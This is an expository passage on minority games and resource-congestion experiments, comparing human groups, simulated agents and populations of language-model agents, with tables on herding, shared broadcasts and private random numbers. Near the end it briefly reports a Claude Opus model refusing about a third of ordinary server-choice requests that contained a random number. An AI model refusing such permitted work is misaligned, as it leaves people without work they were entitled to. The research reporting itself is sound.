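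Eighteen people who each independently took the side road with probability 1/3 would produce the same average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the averages are no evidence of coordination. The numbers also kept fluctuating, which rules out complete sorting into fixed roles. People who changed roads more often tended to earn less. This may mean that a settled habit raised earnings, but it could also be that people who were doing badly had more reason to change.

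The minority game is a harder test because the losers get nothing, so nobody can be content to stay in the majority. Giulio Bottazzi and Giovanna Devetag had people play it in fixed groups of five. On average, the groups had more winners per round than the 1.56 expected from coin-tossing, but fewer than the maximum of two. Thorsten Chmura and Thomas Pitz had nine people choose between two roads for 100 rounds, with a reward for those on the less crowded one. A basic reinforcement model did not fit the choices well until they extended it, which is a reason for caution about the sorting theorems, since these assume quite specific learning rules. The result doesn't show whether the nine people beat coin-tossing, which would give about 3.3 winners per round, against a maximum of four.

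### Drifting to opposite extremes

Physicists found a related kind of sorting in simulations of the evolutionary minority game, which Neil Johnson and three co-authors introduced in 1999. All agents share one prediction, that the side that won the last time the current history occurred will win again. Each agent follows this prediction with its own probability, g, and otherwise does the opposite. It gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. When its score falls below a set limit, the agent replaces g with a random value near the old one and resets its score to zero.

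Agents begin with values of g spread between 0 and 1, and most end up close to 0 or 1. The two groups nearly always make opposite choices, so volatility falls below 1.

An agent's own effect on the vote explains why agents with g near 1/2 do worse than those at the extremes. Suppose there are 101 agents and the population as a whole leans neither towards the prediction nor against it. If one agent always follows the prediction, the other 100 must lean against the prediction just enough to offset that agent's vote, so it wins about half the time. If an agent has g = 1/2, the other 100 are balanced without it, and whenever they split 50 to 50 it loses whichever side it joins. If the others were tossing coins, this would happen in about 8% of rounds, and the undecided agent would win only 46% of the time. Undecided agents therefore reach the limit sooner and have to change g, while agents at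 the extremes tend to keep theirs.

These roles are fairer than those at the bar. An agent at an extreme has a fixed rule, like the frozen agents in the standard game, but the rule sends it to different sides as the record changes. Agents that follow the prediction and agents that do the opposite take turns winning without planning to.

The drift can also reverse. Shahar Hod and Ehud Nakar showed in 2002 that when the penalty for losing is sufficiently larger than the reward for winning, agents gather around g = 1/2. Cautious agents then do better than extreme ones, and the population no longer divides into opposing camps.

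### What keeps people in their roles

A division of roles lasts most easily when each agent would lose by leaving its role. Duffy and Hopkins chose a capacity of 2.1 for this reason. If it had been exactly 2, a second entrant would have earned the same $8 as someone who stayed out, and could have switched between entering and staying out at no cost. Their convergence proof does not cover such cases.

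Fixed roles are easily upset in the minority game, as Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001) note in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*. At the most even split, a loser that changes sides still gets nothing, but its move turns all the previous winners into losers. Losers therefore have no reason to stay on their side, and one switch is enough to upset everyone's roles. Bottazzi and colleagues expect the unequal payoffs to prevent a group from simply repeating the first split it reaches.

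Noise weakens sorting too. If people in the six-person game choose according to a widely used model of imperfect choice, at a noise level that Duffy and Hopkins consider typical, the sorted outcome averages 1.8 entrants with a standard deviation of 0.5, still about half that of the randomizing equilibrium. Roles can therefore reduce variation in entry even when people don't follow them perfectly.

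The theory also assumes that each entrant makes entry less attractive for the others. In new industries, early firms can at first make entry more attractive, because they lead customers and investors to take the business seriously. Organizational researchers call this legitimation. Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, found that people had difficulty coordinating when the game included legitimation, while differences between players and uncertainty about the capacity did little to disrupt coordination. With legitimation, a potential entrant may want to know that others will enter too, which gives people a reason to move together.

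Fixed roles can cause problems if conditions change. If the bar loses two of its six places, the regulars will overfill it every week until some of them stop going. If two regulars move away, the agents who stay home cannot tell that there is room unless they see the attendance or occasionally try the bar.

### Regulars or a rota

The ten people at the bar could instead take turns, each going six weeks out of ten. The group would still earn 64 points a week, but everyone would average 6.4. A rota is just as stable once it is running. Each week, the six whose turn it is would drop from 10 points to 1 by staying home, and the other four would drop from 1 to −2 by going, so nobody gains by breaking it.

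Fixed roles are easier to reach than a rota. There are 210 ways to choose six people out of ten, and if each of the ten goes with probability 0.6, they will fill the bar exactly in about one week in four. After such a week, they can settle into fixed roles by repeating what they just did. For a rota, they have to change places while keeping attendance at six. Suppose that all ten want to be fair, and agree that the four who stayed home last week should go this week. Two of last week's six visitors can then return, but the six have no way of knowing which two. If each returns with probability 1/3, exactly two will return only 33% of the time.

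Simple reinforcement makes taking turns harder, because an enjoyable evening makes an agent more likely to go again the next week, when it should be someone else's turn. To alternate, agents must base their choices on the date or on what happened before. The restaurant customers who moved up one place each day could do this because they had agreed on a ranking in advance.

Duffy and Hopkins saw no turn-taking in their experiment, but the incentives for it were weak. They looked for players taking turns as the only entrant, which would have earned the six players $50.20 per round in total, against $48.40 with two entrants. This requires cooperation in the strict sense, since anyone who joined the lone entrant would earn $8.20 instead of $8 while costing that person $2. Rotating two places would have required no such restraint, but the four outsiders would each have gained less than seven cents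 per round. Their willingness to stay out is weak evidence of what people would accept at the bar, where the gap between the roles is nine points.

People do learn to take turns when there is more to gain from it. In 2005, Dirk Helbing and colleagues reported on route-choice games with two and four players, in which alternating gave higher payoffs than any fixed or random choice. Players first drifted towards equal travel times, and after many rounds they often found a regular alternation that was fair and efficient. These groups were very small, however, and each player in a pair has only one partner to synchronize with.

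Some arrangements, such as the occasional resets that Dhar and colleagues proposed for the minority game, fall between permanent roles and a full rota. Even without resets, efficiency and fairness don't always conflict. In *Probabilistic learning and emergent coordination in a non-cooperative game with heterogeneous agents*, Bottazzi and Devetag (1999) simulated agents that chose strategies with the same kind of noise as in the thermal minority game. Agents that reacted less sharply to differences in score wasted less and shared the winnings more evenly.

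## Populations of language models that reason alike

Agents in the standard minority game differ from the start because each draws its own strategies, and people deciding whether to go to a bar or which road to take have their own habits. Language-model agents may lack such differences. Many can be copies of one model, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Better reasoning might help these agents divide a resource sensibly, but it might also lead them all to the same choice.

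### What copies of one model can achieve

Suppose every agent in a minority game is a copy of the same model and reads exactly the same prompt. Their choices can still differ, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. But each copy has the same probability p of choosing +, and each makes its random draws separately. The average product of two copies' choices is then (2p − 1)², which cannot be negative, so volatility is

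1 + (N − 1) × (2p − 1)².

These copies do best at p = 1/2, which is random play and gives a volatility of 1. Better reasoning can change p but cannot lower volatility any further. If each copy chooses the same side with probability 0.7, volatility is 2.6 for 11 agents and 17 for 101, so the same bias raises volatility more in a larger group. The copies can beat random play only if they see different information, such as a name, a location or a record of their own past choices.

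Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well copies of a model avoid choosing the same answer in a single round. They asked 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One version required only a valid answer. The others rewarded participants for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners agreed.

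| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models' written reasoning shows that they often understood the task. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, they mostly looked for obscure ones, but two copies looking for an obscure city can easily settle on the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. The models were also able to produce alternatives. When 14 of them first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, down from 26%.

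More capable models did at least as well at differing from their copies. Ten of the 16 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When they were rewarded for differing, copies of these models agreed between 11% and 26% of the time, while copies of the other six agreed between 28% and 93% of the time. People still did better than every model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The percentages also can't be converted into volatility, because two people naming random cities would hardly ever agree, while two players tossing coins in the minority game agree half the time.

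In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between models. They had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves and told the models that they were playing copies. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as in a Nash equilibrium, 1 for the best joint result and −1 for the worst. In the game that rewards players for making different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5 because the copies mostly chose the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two frontier models in the test, scored at least 0.86.

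Copies with identical prompts could not have scored that high, because with two options they would choose differently at most half the time, the same rate as in equilibrium. The two prompts must therefore have differed in a way the copies could use. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2. A model could use those labels to assign the first option to Player 1 and the second to Player 2. If so, the frontier model used a small difference that the other models missed, and it would lose this advantage among truly anonymous agents.

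Size did not predict success among the 11 open models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Sinishaw and colleagues tested the two frontier models only in two-agent games because of the cost of including them in games with four to six agents. In a congestion game with two options, two of the small models scored about 0.5, but both fell slightly below equilibrium with three options.

Trying to predict the other agents may not help when they are copies. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes tests in a cooking game where identical agents acting on a shared observation all went to the same workstation, and none prepared the ingredients it needed. An agent that cannot choose between equally good options has the same trouble predicting which one its copy will choose.

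### Copies with different experiences

Repeated play makes it easier for copies to differ, because each builds up its own history. The 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* all ran on GPT-4o, which is now superseded. They differed only in their names, positions, memories and messages from nearby agents. They moved one square at a time on a grid with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt described this situation but gave them no task.

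In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Some agents remained outside until the end, and one repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. Copies can therefore gradually take on different roles without anyone assigning them.

The study is weaker evidence that the copies coordinated well. It has no payoffs and no random baseline, and attendance can change only slowly because agents have to walk to the door. Agents outside the bar stayed put more often when it was crowded, 81.2% of the time, compared with 39.0% when it was not. But they had no direct information about the crowding and could talk only to others outside. Part of this difference may be due to timing, since the bar filled up late in the runs, when some agents had already settled outside.

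Showing copies more of the same information can make them act alike again. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* reports this for the bar game, which ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played for 20 rounds. Each copy saw its own record and a summary of the previous round, and the experimenters varied how many of the others' past choices it could see. The group's earnings tended to fall as the copies saw more, although not with every increase. The copies moved away from what they saw others doing, which is sensible for one agent but creates a new crowd when many do it at once.

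### Do larger models overload a resource more often?

Mori and Johnson make the most direct comparison of larger and smaller models in a game of this kind. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to ask for one unit of a resource that could serve one or two of them. With four agents and room for two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents that each asked independently with probability 1/2 would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. With three agents and room for one, the corresponding baseline, using probability 1/3, is 25.9%. All six models have since been superseded.

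The gap of 19 percentage points may have little to do with model size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities described in the prompts and how the experimenters added randomness. In groups of three larger-model agents with a capacity of one, changing personality alone raised overload from 25%, when the prompts described all three as cautious, to 89%, when they described them as optimistic. An uneven mix of personalities could therefore account for the whole gap. Mori and Johnson also give no margins of error.

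The overload rate of 72.5% seems inconsistent with another of Mori and Johnson's results. When four agents overload a resource with room for two, at least three of them are requesting it, so the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from four-agent runs in a cluster of 42 agents that took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 agents never took part in one, the cluster's average would be at least 23%, so the two results probably don't describe the same runs.

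The random baseline also has an advantage, because the experimenters give it the right probability. The language models knew the capacity and the number of agents, so they could have worked out the same probability, but their prompts told them to collect as many points as possible. Under the payoff rule, an agent also earns a point for holding back during an overload. If four selfish agents all ask with the same probability p, they are in equilibrium when

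(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

The left side is the chance that at most one of the other three asks, in which case asking wins. The right side is the chance that all three ask, in which case holding back wins. The solution is p = 0.65, which causes an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this. The larger models exceeded it, but that need not mean they reasoned badly about their own payoffs. If three agents always ask and the fourth never does, every round is an overload, yet no agent can gain by changing alone.

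The larger models gained little from their behaviour. An overloaded round has at most one winner, and any other round has at most two. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the average is therefore at most 1.28 winners per round, compared with 1.25 for agents that toss coins.

### Seven small models and a crossover at half capacity

Johnson ran a similar game with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The agents used six language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards and could run on a small device without an internet connection. Each model reads a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program then adds up the probabilities of the numbers that fit within the capacity. An agent with a disposition of 1 uses this sum as its probability of asking for the resource, an agent with a disposition of 0 does the reverse, and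 the rest fall in between.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Biased coins that ask with probability capacity/7 |
| 2 | Identical models that adjust their dispositions after wins and losses |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models that adjust their dispositions |
| 5 | As level 4, with a mechanism that forms groups |

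Levels 1 and 2 are calculations, while levels 3 to 5 involved running language models. When the capacity was less than half the population, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. The order changed near a capacity of half the population, where all five curves cross, and levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads once the capacity exceeded about 60% of the population. Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when a resource is scarce and helps when it is plentiful.

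A crossover appears at the same point without any language models. The next table compares the level 1 coins with seven fair coins, whose odds don't depend on the capacity.

| Capacity | Overload with level 1 coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that decide by flipping a fair coin overload the resource often when capacity is low and rarely when it is high, because about half of them request it regardless of capacity. The agents at level 5 may have behaved similarly. They overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds at a capacity of one, and their average demand stayed at about three or four when capacity was ample. If they did behave this way, their low overload rate at high capacities came at least partly from leaving places empty. The level 1 agents also have information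 that the others lack, because their coins are weighted using both the capacity and the number of agents.

The grouping mechanism at level 5 is an extra program that draws together agents with similar dispositions. It usually produced two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. Johnson explains the mechanism's effect by squaring the group sizes. If each group moves as a block, independently of the others, the average of A² is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, whereas a single block of seven gives 7² = 49. The corresponding volatilities are 2.7 and 7, compared with 1 for seven independent agents. The figure of 19 may be too high for opposed groups, because their votes partly cancel, like those of a crowd and its anticrowd. If the two groups always chose opposite sides, their votes would cancel completely and leave only the single agent's vote.

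In a population of 15, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4 when the capacity was six, but increased them by 8.9 points when it was ten. Johnson built the grouping mechanism into the experiment, so the results show what such groups would do but not whether language models would form them, a question Johnson leaves open. At a capacity of one, some agents won 84% of rounds, but as explained earlier, they must have done so mostly by holding back during overloads.

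### Capability and correlated choices

More capable models could do worse in these games if they think more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether they do by giving seven models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that followed from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability had higher correlations. Ability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47% or 58% of the variation in these correlations, depending on the ability test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

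This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from few models. The 21 pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in six of them, and only three or four pairs came from the same company. The models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with any other, even if the two have the same underlying tendencies. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per situation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

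As in the minority game, adding agents does not average out a positive correlation. For the models in the experiment, the variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model's remainder, however many agents took part.

Whether agreement does harm depends on the task. When Ross and colleagues used copies of a language model in a simulated market in place of traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. A trader who buys an underpriced asset helps correct the price even if everyone else does the same. In the minority game, however, a correct forecast becomes wrong as soon as most agents act on it.

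The benefit disappeared when every agent read commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, the price was then five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. Only 42% of the trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for an older Gemini model. That order fits the idea that capability makes shared errors worse. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the more capable models may just have followed instructions more faithfully. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the simulation does not test whether different models would make the same mistake.

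### When too many agents use the better model

Chong and colleagues study how much a better model is worth as more of its competitors adopt it. Suppose that after a certain public history the weaker agents lean towards +, each choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. The stronger agents notice this and choose − with probability q. If a share f of all agents use the stronger model, the expected net vote per agent is

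D = 2ε × (1 − f) − (2q − 1) × f.

The weaker agents pull the vote towards + and the stronger ones pull it towards −. As long as D is positive, + is the crowded side and the stronger agents tend to win. Setting D to zero gives the share at which their advantage vanishes:

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 25%. It would fall to 17% if the stronger model were always right about the lean (q = 1), so a more reliable model loses its advantage sooner.

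Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents herd or share. If they herd, they all keep choosing − however many others do the same, and − becomes the crowded side. If they share, only as many of them choose − as can do so while keeping it the minority side. The table shows the expected numbers for 100 agents with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, where an even split means that − stays just below half.

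| Stronger agents | Their behaviour | Total on + | Total on − | Stronger agents who win | Weaker agents who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Either | 56 | 44 | 80% | 40% |
| 50 | Herding | 40 | 60 | 20% | 60% |
| 50 | Sharing | 50 | 50 | 60% | 40% |

Beyond the threshold, raising q does not change how much the stronger agents can earn by sharing, because they already fill the winning side. If they herd, a higher q makes their losses worse. They do better by sharing, but as usual some of them have to take the losing side, and they have no way to know which ones should.

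Chong and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 agents that saw the last three winning sides and their own recent results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the weaker. Agents scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the advantage is the difference between the two groups' average scores per round. The table leaves out the pilot's runs with private random numbers.

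| Agents using Pro | Measured advantage | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 1.60 |
| 11 | – | – | – | 2.59 |

The results are much closer to herding than to sharing. Agents won about 30% of the time when all 11 used Pro, 37% when all used Flash-Lite, and 38% with coin-tossing. Interpolating between the first two advantages gives a threshold at a share of 0.13. The formula predicts 0.14, using estimates of ε and q from the runs with no Pro agents and with one.

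The close match could easily be luck. Each row comes from two or three runs with 50 scored rounds, and with so little data the predicted threshold could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The advantage of a single Pro agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist. The estimated lean of the weaker agents, 0.039, is barely distinguishable from zero. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, and Pro ran with low reasoning effort, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the strongest models would play.

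The evidence for herding is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Chong and colleagues calculated that six Pro agents following a common rule unrelated to the weaker agents' lean would have a disadvantage of 0.28, almost as large as the one measured, because six out of 11 agents are usually the majority whichever side they choose. In the experiment, Pro agents opposed the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 50% expected if their rule were unrelated to the lean and the 60% expected if it depended on the lean.

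The reversal is therefore good evidence that the Pro agents acted alike but only weak evidence that greater ability caused it. Six copies of a less capable model might lose in the same way if they shared a habit. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this with a block of agents that all use a mid-range model.

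## Shared messages and private differences between agents

Copies of one model can beat coin-tossing in a minority game only if something differs between them. Experiments with language models on simulated roads and servers show how much a shared message can worsen such agents' results, and which differences between the agents help.

### Why identical agents cannot beat coin-tossing

Suppose that the agents in a minority game meet three conditions:

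- They follow the same rule, so the same input gives each of them the same probability of choosing +.
- They all receive the same input in each round.
- Each makes its random draws independently of the others.

If each agent chooses + with probability p in a given round, the product of two agents' choices averages (2p − 1)², as for copies of one model. p can change with the input from round to round, but an average of squares is never negative, so the expected volatility is at least 1.

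A long-run balance between the two sides does not keep volatility low. Suppose 101 identical agents choose + with probability 0.9 in half of all rounds and 0.1 in the other half, depending on the public history. They pick each side equally often, but (2p − 1)² is 0.64 in every round, so volatility is 65.

Any group that reliably does better than coin-tossing must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. The mechanisms that succeed in simulations and human experiments rely on differences in the agents' rules or in what they remember.

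| Mechanism | What differs between agents |
|---|---|
| Standard minority game | The strategies each agent holds |
| Unequal starting scores | Which strategy each agent prefers at first |
| Evolutionary minority game | Each agent's probability of following the last winner |
| Winners stay, some losers switch | The side each agent chose last time |
| Bonus for the strategy in use | Each agent's own past choices |
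| Q-learning and sorting into roles | Each agent's own choices and payoffs |
| Rotation through restaurants | Where each customer ate the day before |

Agents can start out identical and become different as each builds up its own record, as the GPT-4o agents at the bar did. But differences alone don't coordinate them. If 101 agents each choose a side by a single coin toss and keep it forever, they have permanent roles, but their expected volatility is still 1 because nothing has balanced the number of agents on each side. Balancing them requires shared information, such as the result of the last round. If some of the losers respond to that result by switching sides, the larger group shrinks.

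### One warning on two roads

The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues shows how a shared message can affect similar agents. They ran 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini as commuters choosing between two identical roads for 60 days. Each copy saw the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days. Its prompt also included a driver number, a description of how much it minded delays, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers varied only the morning traffic broadcast and ran each version ten times.

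The table gives the results, with travel times converted to volatility using the formula for these roads. The "emptier road" is the one that had fewer drivers the day before.

| Broadcast | Drivers taking the emptier road | Average trip in minutes | Approximate volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 | 45 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 69% | 71 | 14 |
| Name of the emptier road | 54% | 64 | 5 |
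| Name of the emptier road and a warning | 4% | 95 | 44 |
| Coin flips, for comparison | 50% | 60.8 | 1 |

The warning said that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the emptier road, which might then become congested. This kept the agents off that road, so it never became congested. About 96% of them used the other road, and most stayed there day after day. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The crowding is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it persisted in all ten groups even when the experimenters extended the runs to 100 days.

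The agents without a broadcast crowded together for the opposite reason. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents had a slow trip on the second day, and all of them switched roads. Of the other 21, 19 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every day. The agents' personal records differed at first, but because they reacted in the same way, their recent experiences soon became almost the same.

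Naming the emptier road without a warning brought the average response close to an even split. The share of drivers on each road still varied much more from day to day than if each driver had flipped a coin, which accounts for most of the remaining delay. Adding yesterday's times to this broadcast raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, but adding them to the broadcast with a warning reduced it from 95 to 86.

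Other models also responded to the warning, though less strongly. It roughly halved the share of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents that took the emptier road, to 13%, and lengthened their trips by about three and five minutes, respectively. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it reasoned before answering and about 92 minutes when it did not. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, took about 90 minutes with or without the warning. Reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding. The instruction to think about other drivers may have encouraged it in all these models.

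The format of a shared report can also affect whether agents coordinate. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that copies of GPT-5.4 mini moving around a circle lined up when they read others' positions as summary statistics but not as histograms. When each move was large, copies of a Claude model lined up with histograms but not with summary statistics.

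### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play the road game in 12 groups of 20, for 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times, and their trips averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the name of the emptier road along with the warning, and averaged 61.8 minutes. If all 20 drivers chose their road by tossing a coin, the average would be 62.0 minutes, so people avoided the crowding that the agents produced but did hardly better than chance.

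This is a little surprising, because people differed in lasting ways, with some usually taking the emptier road and others usually avoiding it. If they had otherwise chosen independently, differences of this size would have lowered volatility to roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The observed values were about 1.0 and 0.9, so people may also have reacted in partly similar ways. But the gap is less than half a minute of travel time, which is too small to be sure about with only six groups per message.

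In another 24 groups, GPT-5.4 mini agents took some of the 20 places, and everyone received the warning. The people knew that some of the drivers were AI agents, but not how many. For comparison, the table also includes the groups made up only of people or only of agents.

| AI agents among 20 drivers | People taking the emptier road | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, AI agents |
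|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 91% | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | – | 96 | – | 96 |

People increasingly used the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road, five people do best by all taking the other, which gives an average trip of 70 minutes. The groups came within about a minute of that. Because of the imbalance, the agents' trips were almost twice as long as the people's.

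The groups with five agents did slightly better than coin-tossing, with a volatility of about 0.65, probably because the agents and the people followed different rules. If five drivers almost never take the emptier road, each of the other 15 takes it 65% of the time, and all choose independently, the average trip is 61.4 minutes, close to the 61.3 observed. The agents' rule did no harm here because there were few agents and enough people favored the emptier road.

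These comparisons are not fully randomised, because the experimenters first filled the groups that needed more people. If the pattern holds in practice, someone who delegates driving decisions to a widely used agent could do much worse than someone who doesn't, even if the average trip looks acceptable.

### Good news about a server

A shared message can cause crowding even if it is true and useful. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies language-model agents that each have a job to complete on one of two servers. In the main test, nine jobs remain and there is time for one last attempt. Server A has just recovered from a failure and can process six jobs, while server B can process two. The official status report still lists A as unavailable, but some agents also see a record of a job that A has just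 completed.

If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If seven agents choose A and two choose B, they complete eight jobs. If all nine choose A, they complete six and B is idle. The nine agents read the same prompt, so the argument about identical agents applies, except that the benchmark is independent choice instead of coin-tossing. If each agent independently chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p = 0.74.

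After seeing the record, 24 groups of each model completed the following numbers of jobs on average.

| Model | Jobs completed | Requests sent to A |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 | nearly all |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | all |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | all |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 | all except four refusals |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 | about a third |

None reached 7.40. Sol and Opus reasoned at medium effort before answering and still crowded onto A. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A should have chosen B, where its job was certain to succeed, rather than accept a six-in-nine chance at A. Telling Haiku agents that nine jobs remained made no difference. How likely Luna agents were to choose A depended on the layout of the report.

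The results also support the assumption of independent draws. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents chose each server for a given prompt, then predicted the group's total by assuming that each agent chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the prediction missed the average by 0.06 jobs, so the agents' shared probabilities were enough to explain the average loss.

### A random number for each agent

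One remedy is to give identical agents different inputs. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to the server prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
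|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent 74% of its requests to A when the agents shared a number and 73% when their numbers differed. Both are almost exactly the best probability for independent agents, yet the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs. Sol seems to use a threshold, since in a separate test it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 but chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. So when the agents shared a number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everything to A, and the other seven sent most of their requests to B, where only two requests could succeed.

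A private number gives each agent a source of randomness that the model might not have produced itself. Nine agents choosing independently at the rates Sol and Gemini showed would complete about 7.4 and 7.3 jobs, close to the 7.25 they managed. Independent private numbers can raise a herding group's expected total to the independent-choice benchmark of 7.40, but no higher, because the number of agents above any threshold still varies by chance.

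Haiku and Luna largely ignored the numbers. In an earlier test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Explicit instructions had mixed results. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and let the rest choose, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents free to choose also chose B.

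Private numbers also had mixed results in the 11-agent minority game. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a new number every round and told the agents they could use or ignore it. The average correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but barely changed in groups with three. Volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06 in groups with six, though only one of those runs used private numbers, and the Pro agents still lost to the weaker agents in that run.

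Most of these choices did not follow the number. Pro's choices matched the simple rule "A below one half, otherwise B" in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The weaker Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations but matched the rule only 52% of the time. Even so, 11 Flash-Lite agents with private numbers produced the volatility of 0.67 mentioned earlier. Coin tosses would rarely give such a low value over 150 rounds, so these agents were probably not choosing independently. Each agent saw its own past choices and payoffs, which could have helped them offset one another's choices, but nobody has shown that this happened.

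Chong and colleagues calculate how much randomness the stronger agents would need. The earlier example had a 60% lean and stronger agents that opposed it 80% of the time. If half of all agents use the stronger model, these agents must replace at least two-thirds of their choices with coin flips to keep their advantage. If 80% use it, they must replace 92%. The amount of randomness needed therefore depends on how common the stronger model is, and an agent would need that information to choose the right amount.

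### A label and a common plan

*Theory of Scene* combines a difference between agents with a shared way of using it. In its main test, two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets. They choose at the same time without communicating, and in the version that requires them to split up, a target counts only if exactly one of them chooses it. If both agents draw from the same probabilities over eight targets, they choose the same target at least one time in eight. These collisions become harder to avoid as the targets run out, so the chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most 27%.

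In this method, each agent must work out whether the labels and the situation already divide the work, and whether each target needs one agent or several. It then plans for the whole team and takes the part assigned to its own label. For example, both agents might sort the targets by name, with the leader starting at one end and the follower at the other.

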